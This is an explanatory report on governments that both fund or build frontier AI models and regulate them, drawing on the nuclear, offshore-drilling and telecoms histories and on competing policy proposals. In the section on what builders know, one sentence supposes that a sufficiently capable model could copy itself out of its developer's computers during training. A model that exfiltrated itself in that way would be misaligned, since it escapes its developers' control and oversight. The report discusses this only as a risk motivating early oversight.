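# Governments that both build and regulate frontier AI models

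## What it means for a government to build and regulate the same models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The same model can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Private companies in the United States and China train nearly all frontier models. Governments buy these models, and many now write laws about them. Some governments have also begun to build models, fund other people's models or take shares in the companies involved. Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, listed Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among the states directly backing national models. He described governments that build AI as market participants rather than regulators, but many of them are both.

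A state that builds, funds or owns AI models and also regulates AI has a double role. Most of the models at issue are government-built, meaning they come from a public body, a state-owned company or a consortium that the state mainly funds and directs. The worry is that a body that gains from a model's success may be slow to find the model dangerous and even slower to say so.

### The roles a state can hold

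"The government" is too coarse a term for this problem, because a state can stand in at least seven relations to a model:

- funder: it pays for the training, in money or in computing power;
- owner: it holds the model, or shares in the company that made it;
- developer: its own staff or laboratories train the model;
- customer: it buys or uses the model;
- evaluator: it tests the model's capabilities and risks, with or without the power to stop a release;
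- rule-maker: it writes the law and sets the thresholds;
- enforcer: it investigates, fines, or orders a model off the market.

Many of these roles combine without trouble. Most safety regulators both write detailed rules and enforce them. An army that tests a model before buying it has good reason to look for faults that would hurt its own soldiers, but less reason to look for harms to outsiders.

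Some pairs of roles create conflicts of interest when one government holds both. If the same body develops and evaluates a model, staff grade their colleagues' work, and a bad grade reflects on the whole institution. If the state owns a developer and also enforces the rules against it, a fine moves money from one public account to another and lowers the value of the state's holding. An agency that evaluates a model it funded has to announce that it spent public money badly if the result is bad.

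Less obviously, a government can be both an AI company's customer and its rule-maker. In early 2026 the US Department of War quarrelled with the AI company Anthropic, which had supplied its Claude models for classified work but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the quarrel as a contest over who sets the boundary between safe use and strategically necessary use. The government that wanted Anthropic's limits removed would also have to write any law imposing such limits.

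Governments met this problem in railways, electricity and telecommunications long before AI. The standard advice comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The 2024 revision of its *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015) asks states to separate ownership of companies from market regulation and policy-making, because a state that combines them is both a major player and the arbitrator. It also asks them to keep the ownership function separate from any public body that is a main client or supplier of the company, and notes the friction within government when a regulator acts against something the government controls. The advice is non-binding. It is mainly concerned with fair competition between public and private companies, and also with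 undue state influence, so applying it to dangerous capabilities is an inference, though a natural one. The OECD also does not generally apply the guidelines to bodies that carry out ordinary functions of government, which could well include a laboratory inside a ministry.

Giving one organisation both duties can distort what it does, partly because one is easier to measure than the other. The legal scholar Eric Biber, quoted in Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008), argued that agencies systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. A model launch has a date, a budget and a benchmark score, but officials have no such measures to support a promotion when they prevent a catastrophe. Biber was writing about US federal agencies in general, with land management as a leading case, but his description also fits AI evaluation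 well.

### Structural conflict, corruption and capture

A structural conflict of interest lies in an institution's duties, however honest its people are. Most ethics codes address a different kind of conflict. The OECD's *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service* define a conflict of interest as one between an official's public duty and private interests that could improperly influence how the official does the job. A minister who owns shares in the company that supplies the chips has such a conflict. If the shares actually sway her decision, the OECD regards the case as misconduct, abuse of office or even corruption.

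A structural conflict may involve no private interest. Both duties are public, and both may be worthwhile. The Australian state of New South Wales calls this a conflict of duties. *Managing conflicts of duties in the NSW public sector*, from the state's Department of Communities and Justice, warns that such conflicts can erode the legitimacy of an agency's regulatory activities.

Capture of a regulator by industry is another separate failure, because the pressure comes from outside the state, whereas in a structural conflict it comes from within. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper about which AI risks deserve priority, defines capture as the process that turns regulation from the public interest towards the interests of specific groups. The economist George Stigler thought capture was predictable because voters' interest is diffuse, while a large company knows exactly what it wants. *An Instrument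 to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) adds that capture can happen without corruption, through superior expertise, the movement of staff between regulator and industry, and control of the agenda.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An official with shares can sell them or step aside, and limits on hiring between companies and agencies may reduce capture. Neither remedy resolves a structural conflict, because a minister who steps aside leaves the same two duties to her deputy. These failures can also compound one another. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) describes "national champion" laboratories, companies that a government singles out for financial and regulatory support. Such a company can influence its regulator in the ordinary ways, and the government wants to be influenced.

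### A worked example

Suppose that a technology ministry has spent €500 million on a national model, and that the minister has promised to launch it at a summit in six weeks. An agency of the same ministry tests the model. The agency's rule, a year old by now, bars release if the model raises novices' success on a set of dangerous laboratory-planning tasks by 20 percentage points or more over what they manage with a search engine. The test gives 23 points, with a margin of error of 6 points either way. (All the figures are invented.)

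Bias can first enter the decision when the agency judges whether the threshold has been breached. The true figure may be as low as 17, and the rule does not specify who has the burden of proof, so the agency's director can plausibly hold that the evidence has not shown a breach.

A larger trial would narrow the margin of error, but it would take three months. The ministry can order the trial and release the model in the meantime, calling it a preview.

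The agency has even more discretion over what it publishes. It can announce that the model "underwent extensive testing" and withhold the 23, arguing that details of a dangerous capability might help people who want to use it. That reason is legitimate, but it is also very convenient for the agency.

Even if everyone agrees that the model violated the standard, someone still has to choose the sanction. It could range from a ban to a compulsory filter to a letter asking for improvements by a deadline.

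Nobody in this story takes a bribe, and a careful official could defend each choice on its own, so the distortion is hard to detect afterwards. The double role has done no damage if the agency would have treated a private company's model the same way, given the same 23 points. If the agency has never tested a private model, nobody can know whether it would have.

Separating the regulator from the builder would change who gains from resolving doubt one way or the other. It would not improve the evidence, so a separate regulator would face the same margin of error and could also get the answer wrong.

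### Forms of state involvement

A state comes to have a stake in a model by several routes, and each route puts the conflict in a different place.

The most direct way for a government to build a model is to develop it in-house. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which has national laboratories build AI models for science, is a current but partial example, because the government owns the laboratories and contractors run nearly all of them. When a ministry's own staff build the model, a regulator may have no separate company to fine.

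A government can partly separate building models from regulating them by having a state-owned company build them. The OECD counts an enterprise as state-owned if the state owns or controls it, and control can come from the power to appoint most of the board or the chief executive. Good-faith regulation does not normally count as control, however strongly it affects a company. One example of a state-owned company is HUMAIN, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in 2025 to build data centres and Arabic-language models.

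In a publicly funded consortium, private companies and public institutes build models with the state's resources. South Korea is the clearest current example. Its Ministry of Science and ICT supplies computing power to competing teams, scores their models and eliminates the losers. In January 2026, the project dropped two consortia (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). One of them, led by NC AI, the AI arm of the games company NC, included ETRI, a government-funded research institute that had set out to build a large model, so the state was both judge and participant.

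The second round, in August 2026, shows how much discretion such a ministry keeps. *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports that benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and user trials for 25. The ministry eliminated the start-up Motif, although it scored 47 on a well-known outside index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against 37, 35 and 31 for its three rivals. Officials declined to publish the rankings in each category, explaining that the differences were very small and that they had considered the effect on the companies. None of this shows bias, because the outside index measures something narrower, and the ministry's own benchmark also covered Korean language, safety and reliability. But the contest was mainly about quality, and it would have been far harder to accept officials withholding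 a safety result because of its effect on companies.

In the loosest form, a government owns shares in a developer, which gives it an interest in the share price even if it does not direct the company. France's government supported a 2023 financing round of the model developer Mistral, according to Chavez. The US government holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel, which does not build frontier models, and President Trump has shown interest in taking stakes in companies that do.

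The table gives the main roles of seven jurisdictions. The evidence for Saudi Arabia, the European Union and India dates from 2024 and 2025, and their programmes may have changed since.

| Jurisdiction | Builds, funds, owns or buys | Evaluates or regulates | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Builds scientific models; buys frontier models; holds Intel shares | Tests models before release by voluntary agreement; temporarily restricted access to one | The Cairo Review, mid-2026 |
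| UAE | Develops the Falcon models | Sets national AI policy; accepts US export controls in return for computing power | Chavez, 2024; Tony Blair Institute, January 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | Owns HUMAIN; funds power supply for AI | Its data and AI authority issues AI guidance and enforces data protection law | Frazier, 2025, on power supply |
| China | Steers mostly private developers through computing power and state-owned partners | Requires filing and registration of models | The Cairo Review, mid-2026 |
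| European Union | Funds shared supercomputers; member states back companies | The Commission enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models | Chavez, 2024; Frazier, 2025 |
| India | Funds computing power for developers | Its electronics and IT ministry issues AI guidelines | Chavez, 2024 |
| South Korea | Supplies chips to three teams | The same ministry scores the teams and administers the AI Basic Act | The Asia Business Daily, August 2026 |

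### Below the frontier, for now

Most government-built models are well below the frontier, which is unsurprising given their budgets. Singapore launched its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages in 2023 with about $52 million, and Taiwan's TAIDE project had $7.4 million. The institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) puts about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent everywhere else, and concludes that training a frontier model is not feasible for most countries. South Korean officials conceded as much in August, saying that frontier models are evolving too rapidly (Money Today, *National Representative AI Second Selection*, 2026). The government is now considering a new programme to build "frontier-level" models.

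The double role is only partly a problem for the future. A capability becomes dangerous at a fixed level, regardless of how good the best models are, and a national model that trails the leaders by a year or two can still reach that level. States are also becoming both regulators and customers of private frontier models without building any themselves. In 2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 while its agencies were customers for such models. People also cannot easily avoid a model that the state uses on them. *Why Sovereign AI Demands More Than Just Data Centers and Chips* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made this point at a summit in New Delhi, where she said that citizens often cannot opt out of welfare, policing or immigration services.

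### Three views of the double role

On the separation view, whoever builds or owns a model must not regulate it. This extends the OECD's advice on state-owned companies, which concerns fair competition, to safety. The proposed remedy is structural separation, in which the regulator has no part in building, owning or promoting what it regulates.

On the combination view, one government body may, or should, both build and judge models. People who have trained a large model know where to look for its faults. Marcus called government use of AI "dogfooding", a software term for using one's own product, because it tests the state's own guardrails. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* reports that separating conflicting missions within an organisation can cause coordination failures, but also that staff who must both support and restrain the same targets are less certain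 how their work serves the organisation's goals.

Supporters of the exemption view think military and national security AI should be entirely exempt from civilian AI law and overseen by internal bodies. They argue that letting an outsider examine a cyber-weapon creates another way for it to leak.

The separation and combination views disagree mainly on a factual question: how much an institution's duties bias the judgement of honest and expert staff. Carrigan and Poole (2015), writing on regulators in general, do not fully support either view. They hold that conflicting missions matter, but so do the professional backgrounds of the staff and even how near the divisions sit to one another. The two views also disagree about whether anyone who does not build frontier models can test them competently. The exemption view concerns who may see the evidence, so someone can consistently favour separation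 for a ministry's chatbot and exemption for an intelligence agency's hacking tool. Supporters of separation still have to decide how much distance is enough, since a regulator in another building may answer to the same prime minister.

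## The case for separating the regulator from the builder

Advocates of separation argue that an agency that must both promote and police a technology will sometimes have to trade one duty against the other, since an extra test costs money and a stricter rule delays a launch. The agency makes these trade-offs through discretionary judgements, such as how to read a borderline result or how long to let a deadline slip, and outsiders see only the final decision. They therefore cannot check whether the agency is fair to both duties, and even a perfectly fair agency could not prove that it is.

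The argument also depends on the premise that these trade-offs tend to go against safety, which supporters draw from experience. Bob Graham, a former senator who co-chaired the inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, said that the conflict inside the US offshore regulator "consistently led to revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. Juliette Kayyem, who worked on the federal response to the spill, warned in E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* that when one body handles both licensing and safety, the push for licensing "starts to overwhelm".

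### The Atomic Energy Commission

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, and a second law in 1954 made commercial nuclear power possible. The AEC then had to both encourage companies to build reactors and license those reactors. It wanted rules strict enough to protect the public but not so strict that they held back a new industry. Almost any requirement that made a reactor safer also made it more expensive, which could discourage electricity companies from placing the orders the AEC needed.

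During the 1960s a growing number of critics called the AEC's rules too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, supporters of nuclear power agreed with the critics that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. The industry also had a reason to want the separation, because a licence does little to reassure people living near a plant if the agency that issued it wants the plant built.

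President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which ordered the break-up, on 11 October 1974. On 19 January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and a new Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and promotion (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The research agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, and the department still regulates safety at most of its own nuclear sites.

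Conflict of interest was one motive for the split, but the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) gives the bill's purpose as more efficient management. The split did not follow a disaster at a licensed reactor, so it is better evidence that combining the two roles destroys trust than that doing so causes accidents.

### Japan before Fukushima

Japan provides much more direct evidence. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, its government pursued nuclear power for energy security and let the bureaucracy that promoted it also regulate it. By 2011 the regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. On 11 March that year, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

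Japan's parliament set up its own inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), which interviewed 1,167 people and had legal power to demand documents. Its members called the accident "manmade" and described how NISA had failed to enforce safety measures.

Stricter earthquake guidelines came out in 2006, and NISA told operators to check their plants against them by June 2009. TEPCO moved its own deadline to January 2016 without asking anyone. Early checks showed TEPCO that the plant needed many reinforcements, but it had added none to the three oldest reactors when the earthquake struck. NISA also knew the reinforcements were necessary but did not insist on them.

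NISA and TEPCO also knew from 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all electricity there. NISA published nothing about its evaluations and kept no records of them, so outsiders could not have known how it was weighing the danger.

NISA had also told operators that they need not plan for a complete loss of power, which it considered unlikely and already covered by other precautions. It then had the operators draft the report justifying this. The Fukushima commission, a parliamentary inquiry set up after the disaster, discovered the arrangement only by using its legal powers, after NISA had failed to answer several requests. This closely fits the second step of the separation argument, since NISA compromised safety for reasons supplied by the companies it regulated, and the arrangement stayed hidden until after the disaster.

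The commission called NISA's independence from politicians, promoting ministries and operators "a mockery". It wanted a new regulator that was independent of all three and published minutes of its meetings with promoters and operators. Parliament would make the final choice of commissioners, and a strictly applied "no-return rule" would stop staff from going back to the ministries that promote nuclear power. In September 2012 Japan opened a Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the environment ministry.

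### The Minerals Management Service

The US government owned the seabed in the Gulf of Mexico and took a share of the proceeds from the oil that companies drilled there. From 1982 one agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), leased the tracts, collected the money, approved the drilling plans and inspected the rigs. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing eleven workers and releasing more than four million barrels of oil.

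President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in January 2011. The law required the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to promote "expeditious and orderly development" while protecting people and the environment. The commissioners found that the demand for lease revenue and the industry's pressure for faster permits often pushed the agency towards development. They wrote in their full report, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, that MMS had had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" since its creation.

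Their clearest example is a rule requiring companies to run a documented safety management system that also covered their contractors. MMS tried to introduce such a rule under several administrations, but industry opposed it each time, and MMS adopted it only in the autumn of 2010, after the spill.

Within about a month of the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered MMS split into three bodies responsible for leasing, safety and revenue. Graham and his co-chair, William Reilly, thought this did not go far enough, because every division of the interim agency that replaced MMS still reported to the same undersecretary. The National Commission wanted a safety authority with its own statute, secure funding from industry fees, and a technically trained director serving a fixed term of five or six years. The authority would have stayed inside the Interior Department, so even this plan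 would not have made it fully independent.

In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum undid the main part of the split by signing an order that reunites the leasing and safety bureaus in a new Marine Minerals Administration, according to *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026). Burgum promised clearer coordination and "more integrated oversight" in a statement carried by the Journal of Petroleum Technology. Two days before he signed, senior Democrats had asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate the merger. They feared it would weaken oversight, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026).

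### How separation became law

Governments have written the separation of regulator and builder into several kinds of law. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers civilian nuclear power plants, is the nearest legal model for a dangerous technology. Article 8 requires each member state to give its nuclear regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. It also requires "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy.

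Member states enforce the Convention only by reviewing each other's national reports, and no court can fine a state for breaking Article 8. Because the article refers to separating functions, a state can also claim that an agency with its own name is separate enough, even inside the ministry that promotes the industry. Japan had belonged to the Convention since the 1990s, yet NISA remained part of the industry ministry until the accident.

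The OECD's guidelines on state-owned enterprises extend the principle to state companies generally, but they are voluntary. Partly because of a dispute about cheap telephones, EU telecommunications law made much the same separation mandatory.

Belgium's state telephone company, the Régie des télégraphes et des téléphones (RTT), ran the national network and sold telephones. It also set the standards for other companies' telephones and decided which ones to approve. RTT took a retailer, GB-Inno-BM, to court in Brussels for selling unapproved telephones. The court referred the case, *RTT v GB-Inno-BM* (C-18/88), to the European Court of Justice.

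RTT argued that nobody had shown it discriminating against a rival. The Court rejected this defence on 13 December 1991. It held that a state may not give a company that sells telephones the power to set standards for its competitors' telephones and check that they comply, and that an independent body must do this work. The retailer did not have to prove that any decision was biased, because giving RTT this power was itself unlawful. The ruling reflects the idea that outsiders cannot check a promise of internal fairness.

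Article 6 of the European Electronic Communications Code (2018) requires telecoms regulators to be legally distinct from, and functionally independent of, the companies that provide networks, equipment or services. A member state that still owns or controls such a company must keep regulation structurally separate from its activities as owner. The article carries over a provision from 2002.

The analogy with AI is imperfect. RTT's competitors feared it would regulate them too harshly, whereas the main safety worry about a government-built model is that its regulator will be too lenient. The judgment also depends on competition law, so it would give little help against a ministry that builds a model only for its own use.

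Proposals for licensing AI tend to assume that the regulator is separate from the builder without arguing for it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) takes the US nuclear, aviation and drug regulators as its three models for approving AI systems. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes a licensing scheme in detail. A firm applies for permission to train a large model, draws up a certification plan with the regulator, and then runs experiments to show that it meets each of the regulator's requirements. Under this scheme, a ministry that held both roles would be negotiating with itself over the tests its own model had to pass.

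### Should states build at all?

On a stronger version of this view, states should regulate AI and let others build it. Graham and Reilly objected that the divisions of the broken-up agency shared an undersecretary, but the same objection applies higher in government. No reorganisation within the executive removes the conflict at the top, because two separate agencies may answer to one minister, and two ministers to one prime minister, who may have promised the country a national model.

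At the New Delhi summit, Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn said that governments supporting national AI champions want them to grow but must also impose export controls or safety limits on them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. This conflict also arises with private companies.

The stronger proposal, a ban on the state building models, would not by itself remove the conflict of interest. The US government drilled no wells in the Gulf, but its income from leases was enough to create such a conflict. A state that builds no models may still subsidise them, hold shares in their makers or depend on them for its defence. To remove the conflict completely, it would have to give up all of these too, which few governments would consider. A ban would also leave a country wholly dependent on private or foreign models. Giving the regulator its own budget and a fixed-term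 head is a much more modest demand, and probably the better one to defend.

### Was the double role to blame?

The most careful challenge comes from Carrigan, who also studied competing mandates with Poole. *Reform in Real Time* argues that politicians and the public had pushed for more drilling for some fifteen years before the spill. Between 1982 and 1995, MMS staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that included substantial discussion of offshore regulation. Between 1996 and 2009 there was one hearing on regulation, and it mainly concerned drilling on land. The National Commission's own figures support this argument, since the agency's budget for leasing and regulation fell or stayed flat over two decades in which deepwater production boomed.

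Carrigan also doubts that collecting revenue corrupted safety work. The revenue staff worked in Colorado and the regulators mostly near the Gulf, and the two groups had trouble even sharing data, according to The Regulatory Review's report on a seminar he gave. The worst scandals, in which staff took gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with contacts there, happened largely on the revenue side. The inquiry's chief counsel found no evidence that ethical lapses played any part in the blowout, according to a passage reproduced by Bud's Offshore Energy, an industry blog.

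This is a good argument against blaming the revenue office, but a much weaker defence of combining leasing with safety regulation. Carrigan himself describes leasing and regulation as parts of one tightly knit programme, and the leasing side had to get tracts to the industry. Britain and Norway had separated leasing from safety much earlier, over similar concerns about conflicts of interest.

His rival explanation also supports the stronger version of the separation view. If Congress and successive presidents neglected safety because they wanted oil and the money from it, then the government as a whole had a double role, and reorganizing the agency could not have fixed that.

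Capture by industry is the other main possible explanation. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Congress that MMS had largely seen itself as the industry's partner in both of its missions (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*). The Fukushima inquiry traced capture in Japan to the regulators' lack of expertise, and found that NISA's position inside the industry ministry made matters worse. Japan also had a Nuclear Safety Commission outside that ministry. In 1991 one of its panels left the details of severe-accident measures to the operators' judgement, and the inquiry held that the Commission, too, had gone along with TEPCO's inaction. In the United States, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened in 1979, four years after the NRC had become a separate regulator.

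So the double role was not enough on its own to cause any of these failures, and separate regulators have failed too. The evidence that it contributed is strongest for Japan, where the inquiry documented the concealment, and weaker for MMS, where thin budgets and political pressure could explain much of the record. Separation removes one reason for leniency but not the others, which may be why Article 8 covers funding and competence as well as independence.

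### Whether a separate regulator loses expertise

Splitting an agency has drawbacks. Before 1982 two Interior Department bureaus shared the offshore programme, and a House committee complained of "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". One of the bureaus, the US Geological Survey, was failing to collect hundreds of millions of dollars a year in royalties. Congress and the government's auditors supported the new combined agency. Carrigan notes that most commentators worried only that it had not also taken over drilling on land.

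The evidence that separating the two duties destroys expertise is weaker. NISA and MMS both combined the duties, or sat inside a body that did, and the inquiries into them found that neither had enough technical knowledge. The NRC has been separate for half a century, and even Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog that considers the AEC to have been a more focused agency, credits the NRC with a strong technical staff. The National Commission wanted the offshore safety agency to copy the NRC's salary scales for engineers.

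Keeping a separate regulator competent may be harder in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor design lasts for decades, so an engineer who leaves the industry for the regulator has knowledge that stays useful for years. Frontier models change within months, and a regulator that never trains one could quickly fall behind unless it had its own computing power and full access to the models others train.

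### Evidence that would count against the view

If the case for separation is right, bodies that both build and regulate AI models will be more lenient towards their own projects and disclose less about the results. Evidence that they enforce rules as strictly against public bodies as against private ones would weaken the case, as would evidence that one of them repeatedly published damaging findings about its own models. Examples of a separate regulator missing a fault that a builder's staff would have caught would also weaken it.

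Carrigan found that breaking up MMS did little to change how its staff worked together, which is some evidence against separation. But The Regulatory Review reports his finding that US agencies with both regulatory and other functions perform worse on average, perhaps because they have to balance conflicting goals against the need to coordinate. The 2026 merger offers another test. If inspections, penalties and halted operations do not fall relative to the amount of drilling under the new agency, then joining leasing to safety did less harm than its critics expect. If they do fall, it will be hard to separate the merger's effects from those of the other policies of an administration that wants more drilling.

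Supporters of separation should say in advance what counts as separation, for example a different minister, a protected budget, a fixed-term head and a duty to publish. If a regulator that has all of these is still lenient with the state, they should accept that result. If they said after every failure that the split wasn't real, their view would be impossible to refute. Graham and Reilly could fairly say that the 2010 reorganisation wasn't a real split, because they made that complaint at the time.

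## The case for letting one government body do both

Few people argue outright that one government body should both build and regulate frontier models. The case for combining the two roles comes mostly from people who want something close to it, such as a single national project, public ownership of the leading companies or a new version of the Atomic Energy Commission. Some of their arguments support a government that builds models, while others support only a government that tests them well.

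### Testing and building

Government testing has broad support, even among the companies it would test. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the US government's voluntary review of his company's Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks lawmakers to make such tests compulsory for the most capable models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would run the tests. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, a company could go ahead without penalty. These limits suit OpenAI, but the plan also does not require the government to build anything.

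Support for a state that builds is narrower. Cassel's *Sam Altman wonders* quotes Altman as saying in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he did not expect this to happen. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. By September he and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were asking for more state oversight, but Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) points out that neither mentioned nationalisation. Italy's Five Star Movement has called for "state-run" AI to protect public institutions from the power of large technology companies. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public should own the industry if taxpayers have to rescue it. Neither argument implies that the public owner should also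 judge whether its models are safe.

Charles Jennings, a former technology executive, comes closer to supporting a body that does both. In 2023 he proposed nationalising parts of AI under a "Humane AI Commission" modelled loosely on the AEC, according to *What AI nationalization could really look like*. Tanglao (2024), in *To whom does the world belong*, quotes an essay that says the model is attractive because the AEC owned the technology but left most of the work to contractors, which gave it "all the leverage" without having to do everything itself. The National Interest (2025) also draws lessons for AI from the AEC, and credits the system Congress set up in 1954 with keeping American nuclear technology both innovative and safe. But the NRC, not the AEC, has regulated the civilian side for about fifty of the seventy years since.

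A government can also come to do both without ever deciding to. Writers use "soft nationalization" to mean a gradual increase in state control over companies that stay privately owned. The Cairo Review forecasts three stages, but does not recommend them. The government first demands information, through reporting rules and model tests. It then requires its consent for some training runs and releases. Finally, it has companies develop classified models, directs part of their capacity and gives them priority for chips and electricity. By the last stage, government testers would be judging models that companies had developed partly to the government's order, so much of the conflict of interest would exist without any change of ownership.

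### What builders know

People who train a model see its faults first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but it explains why closeness to development matters. Some of the worst dangers could arise before release. A spy could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or a sufficiently capable model could copy itself out of the developer's computers during training. New capabilities can also surprise the developers. An inspector who arrives a few weeks before launch would be too late to deal with any of these problems when they first arise.

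In 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group, proposed that the US government build its own AI, from chips to applications, alongside private industry. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024), Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, argues that some institutions the Department of Energy inherited from the Manhattan Project could help with AI, though he thinks the comparison between AI and nuclear fission soon breaks down.

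The obvious difficulty is hiring. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) complains that most proposals for public AI come from people who see AI from the government's side and misunderstand the industry. In his notes on the Vanderbilt report, he calls its hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff" absurd, given what the leading companies pay. If the best researchers leave, a government laboratory's staff will gain their experience on weaker models than the ones they have to test.

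A separate regulator can also borrow expertise. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes placing government auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and regularly interviewing the companies' employees. OpenAI wants researchers to work temporarily in government. In September 2026 Amodei offered independent auditors permanent access to Anthropic's systems, equal to that of its own employees, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). Such auditors can watch training as it happens, and their careers do not depend on the model's launch. Researchers on loan are a weaker solution, since they may be reluctant to offend an employer they are about to rejoin. Even so, the argument from expertise mostly supports early and continuous access, which a government can require without building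 a model.

### Secrets that only the state holds

Some tests need knowledge that companies do not have. To judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult, and governments keep much of that secret. Without it, a company's staff may not be able to tell a useful answer from a plausible mistake. OpenAI itself lists classified intelligence, expertise in defending against cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and secure computing among the capabilities that "no private company can replicate". Companies may also need government help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights, according to RAND, a research organisation cited by Hastings-Woodhouse.

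These are strong reasons for the state to test frontier models, but they have little bearing on who should build them. OpenAI's own plan would have the security and scientific agencies lend CAISI staff and data, and would give CAISI access to classified computers. A tester needs classified information and a copy of the model, and it can get both without having trained the model.

A defender of the combination view can reply that lending is slow, that agencies guard their secrets from one another, and that each extra body with access adds to the risk of a leak. But it is uncertain whether one large project would be more secure. According to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a single project would probably have fewer separate systems to defend and more money to defend them. It would also be a more tempting target, and might provoke heavier attacks earlier.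 If the project grew large enough, its staff and buildings could give spies more ways in than several smaller projects would.

### The power to stop

A government can order its own laboratory to stop, but it needs a legal power to stop a company, and the company can challenge the order in court. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed a legal challenge on 9 March after the US government designated it a supply-chain risk in February 2026. That case arose from a dispute over military use, but a company could fight a safety order in the same way.

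*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 proposal, takes this reasoning to its limit. It argues that preventing a dangerous model from ever existing requires constant oversight of training and the ability to abort it, so it proposes giving one international facility a monopoly on advanced AI and imposing a moratorium everywhere else. Forethought suggests that central control might also make stopping easier because pooling the West's computing power could speed up its work and lengthen its lead over China. A country with a long lead has time to pause when its models become dangerous.

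But Forethought also explains why this might fail. China might centralise in response or try harder to steal the weights, which would keep the gap from growing. A government that had centralised to beat China would also have told the public for years that the race was vital, so it might find it politically harder to pause even with a longer lead. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation is probably harmful overall, mainly because it concentrates power. Hastings-Woodhouse asks any central project to keep open the option of giving up on rapid AGI and proposes safeguards for this, which suggests that she doesn't take the willingness to stop for granted. Japan's NISA knew that Fukushima needed reinforcing but did not insist on it.

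The US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 without owning it. The Cairo Review describes that decision as improvised among officials, cloud providers and AI companies, and says nobody was sure who had the authority. A law that named the decision-maker would remove that uncertainty, whoever owned the model. Anthropic was also free to say publicly that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The staff of a government laboratory would have far less freedom to contradict their own ministry, and a decision to let a model continue might leave no public record. Litigation is slow, which is a serious drawback in an emergency, but it forces the government to give reasons.

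### Without shareholders

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue for removing the profit motive from AI development. The founders of both companies feared unrestrained corporate AI but, in their view, gave in to the same market incentives. Schneier and Sanders propose turning the companies into public laboratories if they fail financially. These laboratories could limit the computing power spent on training according to its costs and benefits, instead of running rival training projects to impress investors.

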